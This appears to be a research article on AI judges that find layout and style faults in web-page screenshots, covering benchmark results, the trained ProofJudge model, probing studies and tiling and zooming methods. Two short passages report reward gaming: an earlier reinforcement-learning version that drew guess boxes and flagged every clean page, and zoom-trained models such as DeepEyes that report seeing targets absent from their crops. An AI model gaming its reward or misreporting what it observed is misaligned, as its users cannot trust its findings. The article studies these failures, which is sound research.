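A smaller test covers text layout, with 367 faults, 75 clean pages and 71 hard negatives. Its faults include letters that touch, words broken in the middle, and a last line with only one word. They also include a label with wider letter spacing than its siblings and a paragraph with a larger line height than the others.

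### More faults found, more false alarms

Every judge received the same prompt, one screenshot and no target design. All figures in the table are percentages except F1. "Style faults" combines local style faults and transplanted components. ProofJudge is a small model that Sun and colleagues trained for this task, starting from the open model in the last row.

| Judge | Clean real pages flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | General faults found | Style faults found | Precision | F1 |
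|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18 | 18 | 38 | 41 | 35 | 0.37 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 38 | 36 | 45 | 32 | 25 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 82 | 49 | 49 | 22 | 0.31 |
| ProofJudge | 2 | 9 | 59 | 25 | 62 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 83 | 89 | 21 | 33 | 2 | 0.04 |

Argon and ProofJudge each found about 40% of all the faults, so the gap between their F1 scores comes from how many wrong boxes they drew. The published rates imply about 500 for ProofJudge and 1,600 for Argon. Claude Opus 5.5 found the most faults, 49%, and would rank first by recall alone, but it drew roughly 3,700 wrong boxes and flagged most clean pages.

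Sun and colleagues wanted a judge that could filter pages before a designer reviews them. They set a false-alarm limit of 15% on both real and generated clean pages, and ProofJudge was the only judge that met it while finding a useful number of faults. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained to operate interfaces, also met the limit but found almost no faults.

More reasoning did not clearly help. On a subset of 138 pages, Argon and gpt-6.1-sol scored no better at higher effort settings than at their usual ones, and repeating a run at the same setting could change F1 by up to 0.08.

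### How often a flag is right

Suppose 20% of pages have a flaw, and the judge flags 60% of those pages. If it also flags 18% of clean pages, the share of its flags that are right is

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.18) = 0.120 / 0.264, or about 45%.

Out of 1,000 pages, the judge correctly flags 120 and wrongly flags 144. With a false-alarm rate of 62%, it wrongly flags 496, and only 19% of its flags are right. Picking pages at random would do slightly better, at 20%, because the judge then flags a larger share of clean pages than of flawed ones.

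The false-alarm rates in this example are the lowest and highest that commercial judges had on ScreenProof's real clean screens. The 60% detection rate is an assumption, and a judge that raises more false alarms usually catches more flawed pages too. But even if the judge with the 62% false-alarm rate caught 90% of flawed pages, only 27% of its flags would be right.

When most pages are clean, reducing false alarms improves precision, the share of flags that are correct, more than finding more flaws does. If precision starts at 45%, halving the false-alarm rate from 18% to 9% would raise it to 63%, while raising recall from 60% to 80% would raise it only to 53%.

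Flaws may also be rarer than 20%. Two commercial judges looked for general defects on 64 of the generated base pages and reported them on only 11% to 14%. If 10% of pages had a flaw and a judge had 60% recall and an 18% false-alarm rate, 27% of its flags would be correct. The false flags would waste a reviewer's time or, in training, reduce the reward for sound pages.

### Broken words are easy, touching letters are hard

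Recall varies widely between kinds of fault. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the judges found, with the number of faults in brackets.

| Judge | Word broken in the middle (50) | Letters touch (66) | Lone last word (73) | Corner radius (86) | Icon, visibly odd (19) | Icon, looks normal (43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 86 | 17 | 22 | 53 | 26 | 0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 100 | 27 | 25 | 47 | 21 | 0 |
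| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 73 | 55 | 66 | 32 | 7 |
| ProofJudge | 94 | 5 | 14 | 41 | 16 | 0 |

A judge can find a broken word by reading the text, but it has to look at the letters' shapes and spacing to notice that they touch. When the letter spacing was cut by only 0.08 em, Argon found 3% of these faults and gpt-6.1-sol found 9%. Claude found 73% across both strengths of the spacing cut, but it also flagged 80% of the clean pages in this test.

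The commercial judges found between 5% and 19% of the 188 icon faults in the main test. Many of these faults are invisible without outside knowledge. Three AI judges examined 62 of the icons without seeing the labels, and a majority thought only 19 looked out of place on the page. The other 43 break a phone maker's conventions but look normal beside their neighbours, so a judge without a reference has no standard on the page to compare them with. Argon was one of the three, and its failure to recognise some icons as odd may have put them in the "normal" group. Even so, the best judge found only about six of the 19 visibly odd icons.

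Argon found half of the accent-colour faults, although the median colour difference, averaged over the faulty element's box, was a Delta E of only 1.0. That average understates the change because only 2.6% of the pixels in a typical box changed. If the rest stayed the same, the changed pixels differed by nearly 40 units. This is evidence that judges can spot a thin line in a clearly different colour, but not that they can spot a barely noticeable change in shade.

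### When every sibling changes alike

The text layout test makes a faulty page by widening the letter spacing of one label, in a group of at least three similar ones, by 0.06 to 0.3 em. In the matching hard negative, all the labels have the wider spacing. The test makes hard negatives for line height the same way. A judge that compares similar elements should flag hard negatives about as rarely as ordinary clean pages.

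| Judge | Single label with wide spacing found | Clean pages flagged | Hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41% | 32% | 56% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 59% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| ProofJudge | 46% | 15% | 13% |

Each commercial judge flagged hard negatives 16 to 24 percentage points more often than clean pages. Some of their apparent skill at finding the odd label is therefore probably a reaction to wide spacing in general. ProofJudge flagged the two groups at about the same rate and still found 46% of the odd labels, as expected if it compares siblings with each other.

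Some flags on hard negatives may be fair criticism. An extra 0.3 em of letter spacing is 4.8 px in 16 px text, and many designers would object to that on every label.

### Wrong labels in the test

Automatic labels can be wrong even when the record of the code change is exact. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found that 85 (18%) had wrong labels. Some pages labeled clean had a real fault, and some injected changes were hidden or still looked fine. Removing those 85 items changed no judge's F1 by more than 0.01 and did not affect the judges' ranking.

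That check is only partly reassuring, because any errors in the items nobody inspected remain. If the 481 are typical, several hundred more labels are wrong. Hidden changes make every judge's recall look too low, and real faults on "clean" pages make the false-alarm rates look too high.

A separate check suggests the second effect is small. Three AI judges looked for problems on 75 clean generated pages, and on 13 of them at least two judges drew a box around the same place, such as a button floating over rows of a list. Removing those 13 pages lowered Argon's false-alarm rate on that subset from 20% to 16%, gpt-6.1-sol's from 41% to 39% and ProofJudge's from 11% to 7%.

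### Training ProofJudge

ProofJudge starts from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues left the original weights unchanged, including the vision encoder, and trained a LoRA, a set of small matrices added to the layers of the language model. Each training example pairs a screenshot with the correct verdict and, for each fault, a box, a type and a reason. Of the 17,285 training examples, 42% are clean and the rest have one to four faults. None comes from the page requirements used for the test. Because two training runs with different random seeds could differ by 0.04 in F1, the researchers trained the model twice and averaged the added matrices.

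ProofJudge's verdict includes a probability that the page is clean, and the software keeps the findings only if that probability is below about 1.1%. This threshold cuts the share of clean pages that ProofJudge flags from 25% to 2% for real pages and from 58% to 9% for generated ones. F1 barely changes, from 0.46 to 0.48. The low false-alarm rate therefore depends on the threshold, but the lead in F1 does not. The commercial judges had no such threshold, so the comparison of false alarms is somewhat uneven.

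Two earlier versions, trained on unbalanced data, apparently learned to tell real screens from generated ones rather than faulty screens from clean ones. One was trained on a set in which every faulty screen was generated and every real screen was clean. It flagged 49% of clean generated pages but only 4% of real ones. The other was trained with 2,592 additional real screenshots, all labelled clean, and flagged none of the faulty real screens in the OwlEye collection. The final model may still separate real from generated screens to some extent, since without the threshold it flags generated pages more than twice as often as real ones.

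Sun and colleagues also trained an earlier version by reinforcement learning, with a reward that made guessing worthwhile. On a clean page, drawing a box cost the model c points. On a faulty page, drawing a wrong box earned s − 0.05 points more than staying silent. If p is the model's estimate of the probability that the page is clean, a wrong box still raises the expected reward when

(1 − p) × (s − 0.05) > p × c, or p < (s − 0.05) / (c + s − 0.05).

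With c = 1 and s = 0.6, the limit is 0.55 / 1.55, or about 0.36. Drawing even a random box raised the model's expected reward whenever it estimated that the page was less than 36% likely to be clean. It ended up flagging all 75 clean generated pages in its test. Under a stricter reward, with c = 1.5 and s = 0, the model never gained from a wrong guess. False alarms fell from 37% to 18%, but the share of general faults found also fell, from 57% to 40%. The final ProofJudge uses no reinforcement learning.

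ProofJudge still misses many small faults. It found 25% of the style faults, while Argon found 41%, and it found only 5% of all foreign icons. In the text layout test, it found 5% of the touching letters and none of the 17 paragraphs with an unusually large line height. Its F1 of 0.48 is probably slightly inflated, because the same software made the faults for both training and testing, and the researchers had seen the test scores of seven variants when they chose this one.

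ProofJudge can also serve as a first filter for a larger judge. When gpt-6.1-sol examined only the 42% of pages that ProofJudge flagged, its false alarms fell from 38% to 1% on clean real pages and from 36% to 4% on clean generated ones. Its recall fell too, from 37% to 28%. Combining the findings of ProofJudge and Argon raised both recall and false alarms. Together they found 55% of the faults, but flagged 20% of clean real pages and 24% of clean generated ones.

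### Real screenshots from OwlEye

OwlEye is an older tool that judges screens without a reference. It uses a convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition model. According to *Owl Eyes*, it found 26 previously undetected issues in popular Android apps that were confirmed or fixed. Its successor, described in *Nighthawk* (2022), draws a box around each issue. *Nighthawk* notes that OwlEye needed many faulty screens for training and that these took a long time to collect, a problem that fault injection also addresses.

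On the 600 OwlEye screenshots that Sun and colleagues used, ProofJudge flagged 25% of the normal screens and Argon flagged 28%. ProofJudge recognised only 71% of the faulty screens, however, while Argon recognised 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 99% but flagged 53% of the normal screens. ProofJudge's threshold did not carry over well, since ProofJudge had flagged only 2% of the clean real screens in ScreenProof. But some of the extra flags may be correct, because a screen without one of OwlEye's five display issues can still have another fault.

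The commercial judges' recall is much higher here than on ScreenProof, probably because OwlEye's issues are mostly obvious breakages such as missing images and overlapping text. A judge also only has to give the right verdict on the whole screen, not draw a box around the fault.

The ranking of 21 judges and variants by false alarms on ScreenProof's real screens closely matched their ranking on OwlEye's normal screens, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation for F1 was 0.58, so ScreenProof is a better guide to which judges will raise false alarms on other real screens than to which will do best overall.

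### Wrong findings get in the way of repairs

Sun and colleagues tested whether a judge's findings help a model repair a page. They used 85 pages that each had one wrong corner radius, accent colour or surface material, and 40 clean pages. The fixer, gpt-6.1-sol, received the page's HTML, its screenshot and one of several hints. They counted a fault as fixed if at least three-quarters of the wrong pixels inside its box matched the original after the repair, and a clean page as harmed if more than 1% of its pixels changed.

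| Help given to the fixer | Faults fixed | Clean pages harmed |
|---|---|---|
| None: fix whatever does not match | 95% | 12% |
| The true finding | 95% | 0% |
| Argon's findings | 55% | 15% |
| ProofJudge's findings | 25% | 0% |
| Argon only selects pages to fix | 72% | 10% |
| ProofJudge only selects pages to fix | 28% | 5% |

Argon's findings lowered the fix rate from 95% to 55% because the fixer was told to repair the reported problems that were real and change nothing else. If Argon boxed the wrong element, the fixer had to leave the real fault alone. When Argon only selected the pages, the fixer could look for the fault itself and repaired 72%. ProofJudge's findings did little harm but left most faults in place, because it often reported nothing. The harm figures are rough, since 12% of 40 pages is only five pages and each condition ran once.

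As the fixer, gpt-6.1-sol succeeded 95% of the time without a hint. But as a judge working from screenshots alone, it found 47% of the corner-radius, 40% of the colour and 54% of the material faults in the main test. Access to the code probably explains much of the difference, although an injected style rule may be easier to spot in code than an inconsistency that a generator writes itself.

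## Whether models fail to see a flaw or fail to report it

In ScreenProof's repair test, gpt-6.1-sol fixed 95% of the style faults when it had the page's HTML. With only screenshots, it found about half of the same kinds of fault. That score doesn't show whether the model never received the information it needed to find the rest, or received it and failed to use it. Developers need to know which, because a sharper screenshot won't help if the model already has the information.

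### Four places where a flaw can be lost

A judge can lose the 4 px error in the row of cards at four points.

1. Encoder loss: the vision encoder produces practically the same vectors for the even row and the uneven one. Shrinking the screenshot beforehand can cause this.
2. Hand-off loss: the encoder's vectors differ, but the difference disappears on the way into the language model, or arrives in a form that the model does not turn into words.
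3. Attention loss: the information is usable, but the model gives too little weight to the tokens that cover the gaps when it writes its answer.
4. Judgement loss: the model registers that one gap is wider but does not treat this as a fault.

Researchers usually test whether an encoder has lost visual information with a linear probe. They leave the encoder unchanged, run labelled images through it, and train a simple classifier to predict each label from the resulting vectors. The classifier only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, so it can do little visual processing. If it distinguishes even rows from uneven ones on new pages, the encoder has kept the difference. If it fails, the difference is either missing or present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

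Researchers look for hand-off loss by repeating the probe at later stages of the model. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, placed probes at the encoder, after the connector (the small network that passes image vectors to the language model) and at the language model's output. If accuracy is high at one stage and drops at the next, the information was lost between them.

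To test for attention loss, a tester has to intervene, either by changing how much weight the model gives to the region or by drawing a box around it, and see whether the answer changes. To test for judgement loss, a tester can ask which gap is wider and then, in a separate session, whether anything on the page is wrong. A model that identifies the wider gap but reports no problem with the page has detected the difference without judging it to be a flaw.

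Probes require access to a model's internal vectors. Outsiders don't have that access for Claude, Gemini or GPT, so they have to rely on questions, boxes and crops.

### BlindTest

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) raised the question in *Vision language models are blind* with BlindTest, a benchmark of seven tasks using simple shapes. Models have to say whether two circles touch or overlap, how many times two lines cross, and which letter of a word is circled in red. They also count overlapping shapes, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and the coloured paths between two stations on a map.

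GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58% accuracy across the tasks, compared with 24% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 78%. The circle task is the closest to layout, because its narrowest gap is 5% of a circle's diameter, or just under 3 px in the smallest images. The four models averaged 87% on it, compared with 50% for guessing, and GPT-4o made mistakes even when the gap was half a diameter wide. Accuracy was similar whether the image was 384 or 1,155 px wide, so low resolution does not explain the errors.

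The researchers then probed two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B and Phi-3.5, on the circle and line tasks. The probes were right at least 99.4% of the time, both before and after the connector. The models scored 73% and 84% on circles, and 33% and 38% on lines, where guessing would score 33%. In both tasks, the necessary information reached the language model, but the model often failed to use it.

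The probe results are strong evidence about circles and lines on a blank background, but on a web page the 4 px error takes up a small part of one token among a thousand or more. If a probe trained on real screenshots could not distinguish evenly spaced rows from unevenly spaced ones, information lost in the encoder would be the better explanation for layout errors, whatever the result for circles. The probes also had an advantage over the models, since each was trained on thousands of examples of a single question.

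### The 51 neuropsychological tests

A 2025 study compared three models of the same generation, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with people on a wider range of visual skills. It used 51 tests, 29 from batteries that clinicians and researchers use to assess human vision and 22 based on experimental psychology. Clinicians usually call a patient impaired who scores more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. By that rule, GPT-4o and Claude were each impaired on 18 of the 50 tests with suitable norms, and Gemini on 16.

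The models slightly outperformed people at recognising objects. They did much worse at comparing lengths, sizes and orientations, and with overlapping shapes, which are skills a layout judge needs. The three models had similar strengths and weaknesses, with correlations above 0.79 between their scores across the tests. However, most of the tests that asked for a name were object-recognition tests, so the type of answer could explain part of the difference. The study measured only answers, so it cannot show where the information was lost.

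Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all three models. Newer ones do well on some fine comparisons, as GPT-6 Astra did on letter spacing in Benson's FontBench. But every commercial judge in ScreenProof missed more than half of the faults, so the weakness has not disappeared.

### Evidence for hand-off loss

Charts are more informative than circles because a model has to report positions. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on scatter plots. Probes read each point's coordinates from all three encoders with 100% accuracy. In LLaVA-OneVision, probe accuracy dropped sharply inside the language model and did not recover. On crowded plots, LLaVA-OneVision and LLaMA-3.2 listed only about 20% of the coordinates correctly, and both did much better on most of the basic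 questions when the researchers gave them the correct coordinates.

The points sat on whole-number positions from 0 to 8, so the probes only had to tell widely separated positions apart. The result does not show that an encoder retains a 4 px offset. Tartaglini and colleagues caution that a probe may use features that the model does not use. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) adds that probes can overstate how much a model relies on the image unless researchers check what happens when they remove the image.

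The connector could also cause these errors. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar vectors, before and after this step and found that 40–60% of them changed. Models also struggled with questions about the parts of an image that the connector had distorted most. These findings are compatible with the BlindTest probes, because a connector can rearrange the vectors and still leave a particular fact easy to read from them.

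Some visual information is lost in the encoder. According to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), the encoder in LLaVA-OneVision did worse than the original SigLIP on all six probing tasks, so the additional training had removed some of this information. But a weaker encoder doesn't necessarily lead to worse answers. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the image vectors of three models, and the language models largely made up for the weakening.

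*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often each explanation applies. In 84% of a LLaVA model's errors and 70% of a Qwen model's, the model had encoded the evidence it needed but had not used it. Allowing for imperfect probes, the shares were still at least 77.5% and 61%. The questions were about object attributes such as colour, material or shape, so the shares for spacing errors could be very different. If models had encoded the needed evidence in only a small share of spacing errors, that would refute the hand-off explanation for layout.

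### Details that have no name

Language models may leave information unused because they rely on names. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked a point or shape in one picture and asked models to find its match among four options in another. Some targets, such as a bicycle pedal or a star, had ordinary names, while others, such as the joint between two tubes of a bicycle frame or a random squiggle, did not.

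The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's scores in per cent. Guessing would give 25. For the last column, the researchers chose the option whose internal vectors were most similar to the target's, rather than using the model's answer.

| Target | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning | Match by internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named point | 54 | 65 | 69 |
| Unnamed point | 40 | 48 | 62 |
| Common shape | 100 | 100 | 100 |
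| Squiggle | 57 | 38 | 86 |

These vectors come from inside the language model, so the information had already passed the connector. The last column gives the score from the model's best layer, which slightly overstates performance. That score is also lower for the unnamed targets, so poorer encoding explains part of the difference. But poorer encoding cannot explain why reasoning step by step lowered the score on squiggles by 19 points. Without a name for the squiggles, the model wrote inaccurate descriptions and then relied on them.

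The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B to name each squiggle with an arbitrary word, such as "cup" or "anchor", without training it to compare pictures. Its score on the matching task rose from 29% to 86%. When the names were random strings of characters, the score rose to 63%.

Besides names, direct training also helped. After training on 1,000 pairs of squiggle pictures, the same model scored 99% on new squiggles. Its score on small mazes, which it had never seen in training, rose from 34% to 99%, but its score on the largest mazes rose only to 63%.

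A row of cards is still called a row of cards when its gaps are uneven. "Uneven spacing" is a familiar phrase, but a model has to compare the gaps to know whether it applies. The judges in ScreenProof found broken words more easily than touching letters, which fits this explanation, although a broken word is also a larger change.

Researchers could teach a model a name for a 4 px layout offset and then measure whether it detects more of them. If detection did not improve, even though a probe could still read the offset from the model's vectors, the lack of a name would not be the cause of the missed offsets.

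### Looking in the right place

*Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy fell when researchers gradually reduced its attention to the relevant part of a picture.

But several studies found that models can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025), four older open models attended to the correct region about as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) reports that attention maps for medical scans were closely matched between right and wrong answers. In *ConFoThinking* (2026), a model's middle layers attended to the right region, but the model gave the wrong coordinates. GPT-5's results on GUI-Primitives may have a similar cause, since it usually chose the right element from two marked ones but often clicked in the wrong place.

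A model can also look at the right spot and answer from memory. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found this with altered flags and logos and with three-legged animals. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many models gave the same answer to a well-known optical illusion after the researchers changed the picture. In BlindTest, when Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted the circles in images with more than five overlapping circles, it almost always answered "five", the number in the Olympic logo. A model judging an interface might likewise report even spacing between cards if the cards in its training data were usually evenly spaced.

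Attention loss is therefore a poor general explanation, but it may be more common in judging, because a request to find any flaw on a page doesn't specify where to look, as a question about a particular object does. Drawing a box around the third card would test this. If the judge still missed the 4 px error, misdirected attention could not be the main cause.

### Knowing that it is a fault

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) developed a way to sort errors by asking follow-up questions. They tested four open models on questions such as where a pictured insect is native to. The pictures showed celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. If a model answered wrongly, they checked whether it recognised the subject. It had to say yes to the correct name and no to three wrong ones. If it passed, they asked the original question again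 with the name included.

In the most common error, the model recognised the subject but still answered incorrectly after being told its name. This happened on 51–64% of the questions about species and 37–38% of the others. Models failed to recognise the subject on 6–26% of all questions, depending on the model and the dataset. On another 13–21%, they answered correctly only after being told the name.

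The same procedure would work for the row of cards:

1. Ask whether the second gap is wider than the first, and ask about three differences that do not exist. The judge has seen the error only if it says yes to the real difference and no to the others.
2. Ask whether the page has a layout fault.
3. If the judge saw the difference but passed the page, tell it that the gaps are 24 and 28 px and ask again. If it now reports a fault, it knew the rule but did not apply it. If it still passes the page, it lacks the rule or considers the difference acceptable.

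The questions about differences that do not exist are essential, because judges flag so many clean pages.

Missing knowledge is probably a smaller problem for layout than for insects, because the rule that matching gaps should be equal is common knowledge. Phone makers' icon conventions are an exception. The commercial judges in ScreenProof missed nearly all the icons that broke one of these conventions but looked normal on the page.

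Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict the type of error before the model answered. Based on the prediction, GPT-5 then repaired the image, named the subject, reworded the question or supplied facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most cases the largest part of the gain came from supplying facts, which would probably help whatever type of error was predicted. The probes were barely able to distinguish facts the model lacked from facts it had stored but failed to recall. If remedies chosen at random worked as well as matched ones, predicting the error type would have no practical value.

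### Which remedies fit which loss

Higher resolution can help with encoder loss, because an error that downscaling shrinks from 4 px to 1 px may barely change the encoder's vectors. A close-up can also help with attention loss, because it removes most of the rest of the page. Neither gives the model a rule it lacks or teaches it to use details it already has. Higher resolution is therefore unlikely to fix errors like those in BlindTest, where larger images made little difference.

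Training on labelled flaws is more likely to help with hand-off and judgement loss. ProofJudge found nearly three times as many general faults as the untrained model with the same vision encoder, so the encoder must already have kept enough information about many of the faults the untrained model missed. ProofJudge still missed nearly all the touching letters, perhaps because the encoder loses that detail, the training did not teach the model to use it, or the model's strict threshold suppressed correct findings.

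Training does not eliminate errors, even when the encoder has the information. The three models that Tartaglini and colleagues tested scored between 54% and 67% on chart questions at first, and between 78% and 86% after training on up to 100,000 examples.

The size of the flaws in the training set probably matters too. In BlindTest, a probe trained on circles with a gap or overlap of 5% of their diameter was also perfect at 25%, but a probe trained at 25% did poorly at 5%. If judges learn similarly, training them on obvious 30 px errors would not prepare them to notice a 4 px error.

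## Zooming, cropping and tiling screenshots

A close-up uses more tokens to represent the same part of a page. Software can cut a screenshot into fixed tiles, crop it around particular elements, or let the model choose where to zoom. But most close-ups leave out the rest of the page, and the 4 px error in the row of cards is visible only when the crop also includes the narrower gap in that row.

### Fixed tiles with overlap

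A tiling program takes no account of what is on the page:

1. Choose a tile side T and an overlap v. Each tile starts T − v pixels after the previous one.
2. For a page side of length L, use (L − v) / (T − v) tiles, rounded up, and shift the last tile back so that it ends at the edge of the page.
3. Ask the judge to draw a box around each fault in each tile.
4. Add the position of the tile's top-left corner to each box to find its place on the page.
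5. Merge boxes that mark the same place, because anything in an overlap appears in more than one tile.

With 1,000 px tiles and a 200 px overlap, the 1,440 × 6,000 px page needs 2 columns (1,240 / 800 = 1.55, rounded up) and 8 rows (5,800 / 800 = 7.25, rounded up), for a total of 16 tiles.

Claude models accept tiles of this size without shrinking them, so the error stays at 4 px. By default, gpt-6-astra already receives the long page at full size, so tiling adds no pixels but raises the number of patches from 8,460 to 16,384.

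Tiling cannot restore detail that an earlier step removed. *Secret MCP* (2026), a system that writes design specifications from screenshots, scales each desktop page to at most 1,200 px wide and compresses it as a JPEG before cutting it into tiles. The 4 px error would therefore already be down to 3.3 px before tiling.

With a 200 px overlap, anything up to 200 px wide and tall appears whole in at least one tile, but the cards are 296 px wide. The row runs from x = 24 to x = 964, so the left column of tiles, which ends at x = 1,000, shows both gaps. The right column starts at x = 440 and shows only part of the second card, the 28 px gap and the third card, so a judge looking at that tile can't compare the 28 px gap with the 24 px one. No tile shows the row together with a heading 3,000 px further up, so a judge can't check from a single tile whether their right edges align.

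A card cut off by the edge of a tile can also look like a defect. *AesCode* (2026), a method for training models to generate attractive web pages, prompts its judge to count an element that stops midway at the edge of the image as a real defect. This makes sense there because the image shows everything the page's user would see. With tiles, the same instruction would cause false alarms at the cuts, so the prompt should identify which edges were created by tiling.

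Full-width slices avoid vertical cuts through rows. *AUV-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand and generate attractive interfaces, cuts pages taller than 1,800 px into slices of that height that overlap by 180 px. The model receives a 1,500 px high overview of the whole page before the slices. The long page would need four slices and an overview.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose the judge flags a page whenever it flags any tile. If each clean tile has a probability q of drawing a false alarm, independently of the others, the false-alarm rate for a clean page with n tiles is

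1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the judge wrongly flags 3% of clean tiles and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one tile on a clean 16-tile page is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. To stay within the 15% limit that Sun and colleagues set for whole pages, the judge could flag only about 1% of clean tiles.

The table compares three ways of showing the long page to Claude 4.7 or a later model. The last column assumes the judge evaluates each image separately, with a 3% false-alarm rate per image.

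| View | Images | Image tokens | 4 px becomes | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page | 1 | 2,116 | 1.7 px | 3% |
| Full-width slices and overview | 5 | about 13,000 | 4 px in slices, 1 px in overview | 14% |
| 1,000 px tiles | 16 | 20,736 | 4 px | 39% |

False alarms in different tiles are unlikely to be independent, since a judge that wrongly flags a page's wide letter spacing in one tile may flag it in every tile. With 16 tiles per page and a 3% false-alarm rate per tile, the share of pages with at least one false alarm could range from 3%, if the false alarms always occur on the same pages, to 48%, if no page has more than one. Testers therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate on whole pages.

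Longer pages need more tiles, and each tile is another chance for a false alarm. *WebOverlay* (2026), a detector of pop-ups and banners, would need a median of 4 tiles to cover a page in its dataset, and 27 for the longest. At a false-alarm rate of 3% per tile, the chance of at least one false alarm is 11% for a 4-tile page and 56% for a 27-tile page. WebOverlay checks only three tiles, at the top, middle and bottom, because full-page screenshots place elements that are fixed to the browser window there. A layout judge cannot skip the other tiles, because an uneven row of cards could be anywhere on the page.

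### Crops around elements

Element crops follow the page's content instead of a grid:

1. Get the bounding box of each element or group, either from the DOM or from a model that detects elements.
2. Widen the box to include some of its surroundings.
3. Cut that region from the original screenshot, enlarge it and show it to the judge.
4. Convert the judge's boxes back to page coordinates.

*WebGen-V Bench* (2025) finds the visible containers in a page's DOM and uses Playwright to save a separate screenshot of each. The model judging the page can then see a whole section, such as pricing, in one image, but it still cannot compare that section's edges with those of the section above.

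How much to widen the box matters for layout flaws. *MHVF* (2026), a method for locating an element from an instruction, sets the initial width of the crop to

w_c = max(β × w_b, ρ × W),

where w_b is the width of the box, W is the width of the screenshot, β sets the amount of context and ρ sets a minimum share of the screenshot. The same rule applies to the height.

For the third card, w_b is 296 px and the centre is at x = 816. With β = 2 and a small ρ, the crop is 592 px wide and starts at x = 520. It shows the 28 px gap but not the 24 px gap, so the uneven spacing isn't visible. To include the first gap, which starts at x = 320, the crop must be 992 px wide, or 69% of the page's width, which requires a β of about 3.35.

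A tight crop therefore suits faults within one element, such as touching letters or a clipped label, but a crop of the whole group of siblings is better for misalignment and uneven spacing. Placing separate crops of the three buttons side by side would make their colours and corners easy to compare but would erase the gaps between the cards.

### Letting the model choose where to zoom

V* (Wu and Xie, 2023) searches a high-resolution image when a model cannot immediately answer a question about it. It uses common-sense knowledge and clues from the scene to find the relevant objects, then gives the model both the overall image and the regions found. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* later used models' internal states, such as attention, to choose the crop without further training.

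*DeepEyes* (2025) made zooming part of the model's reasoning and trained it by reinforcement learning. The procedure is a loop:

1. The model receives the question and the whole image, and reasons in text.
2. It either answers or gives the coordinates of one or more boxes.
3. Software cuts out those regions and adds the crops to the model's input.
4. The model continues with all the earlier text and images available, and repeats the loop until it answers.

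Letting the model zoom in on demand keeps the whole page available and uses tokens on detail only for the regions it selects. This is less reliable for judging layouts, because a model that detects nothing odd about a row of cards in the full screenshot may never zoom in on it.

Zooming in also does not ensure that a model uses what the crop shows. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested three models trained to zoom. They replaced each model's first crop with one that contained the target or one that did not. DeepEyes reported seeing the target in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it, and PixelReasoner in 57%. CodeV rarely made that mistake but failed to recognise the target in 88% of the crops that contained it. All three zoomed on more than 94% of questions, yet zooming raised their accuracy by at most 3.0 percentage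 points and sometimes lowered it.

The researchers suspect that the training questions were too easy. If a model can answer from the whole image, it earns the reward however it interprets the crop. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, the model's accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on the V* benchmark, a set of questions about small details in large images. During the same training, it learned to say that the first crop always contained the target.

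As a remedy, they trained on questions that the current model answered more accurately when given the correct crop. Accuracy on V* rose from 78.5% to 90.1%. The new model reported the target in only 2.2% of the crops that lacked it, but this rate was 18.2% for crops it chose itself.

A judge that behaved like DeepEyes would confirm nearly every flaw it initially flagged, and the close-ups would make its false alarms look well supported. *R^2* (2026), which examines redundant zooming, counts a crop as necessary only if it reveals a relevant detail that was hard to see before. Under that definition, a correct answer after zooming does not prove that the crop helped.

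### What enlarging a region adds

Zooming in removes the background, spreads the region over more tokens and may supply pixels that were lost when the image was shrunk. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They marked the correct region in advance, so the models did not have to find it.

On V*, the models answered 48% to 59% of questions correctly when the first image was shrunk to about a quarter of the original's width and height, leaving one-seventeenth of the pixels. Adding a crop from the original raised accuracy to more than 90%. The crop added 11 to 15 percentage points even when the two Qwen models had already received the full-size original.

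Ge and colleagues then tested whether the errors that zooming fixed could also be fixed without restoring lost pixels. At the 17-fold reduction, enlarging the relevant region of the blurry image that the model had already seen fixed 47% to 73% of these errors, while enlarging a random region fixed only 1% to 3%. Cropping to the relevant region without enlarging it fixed far fewer errors than enlarging it did. Most of the benefit of zooming therefore came from giving the region more tokens, not from restoring lost pixels.

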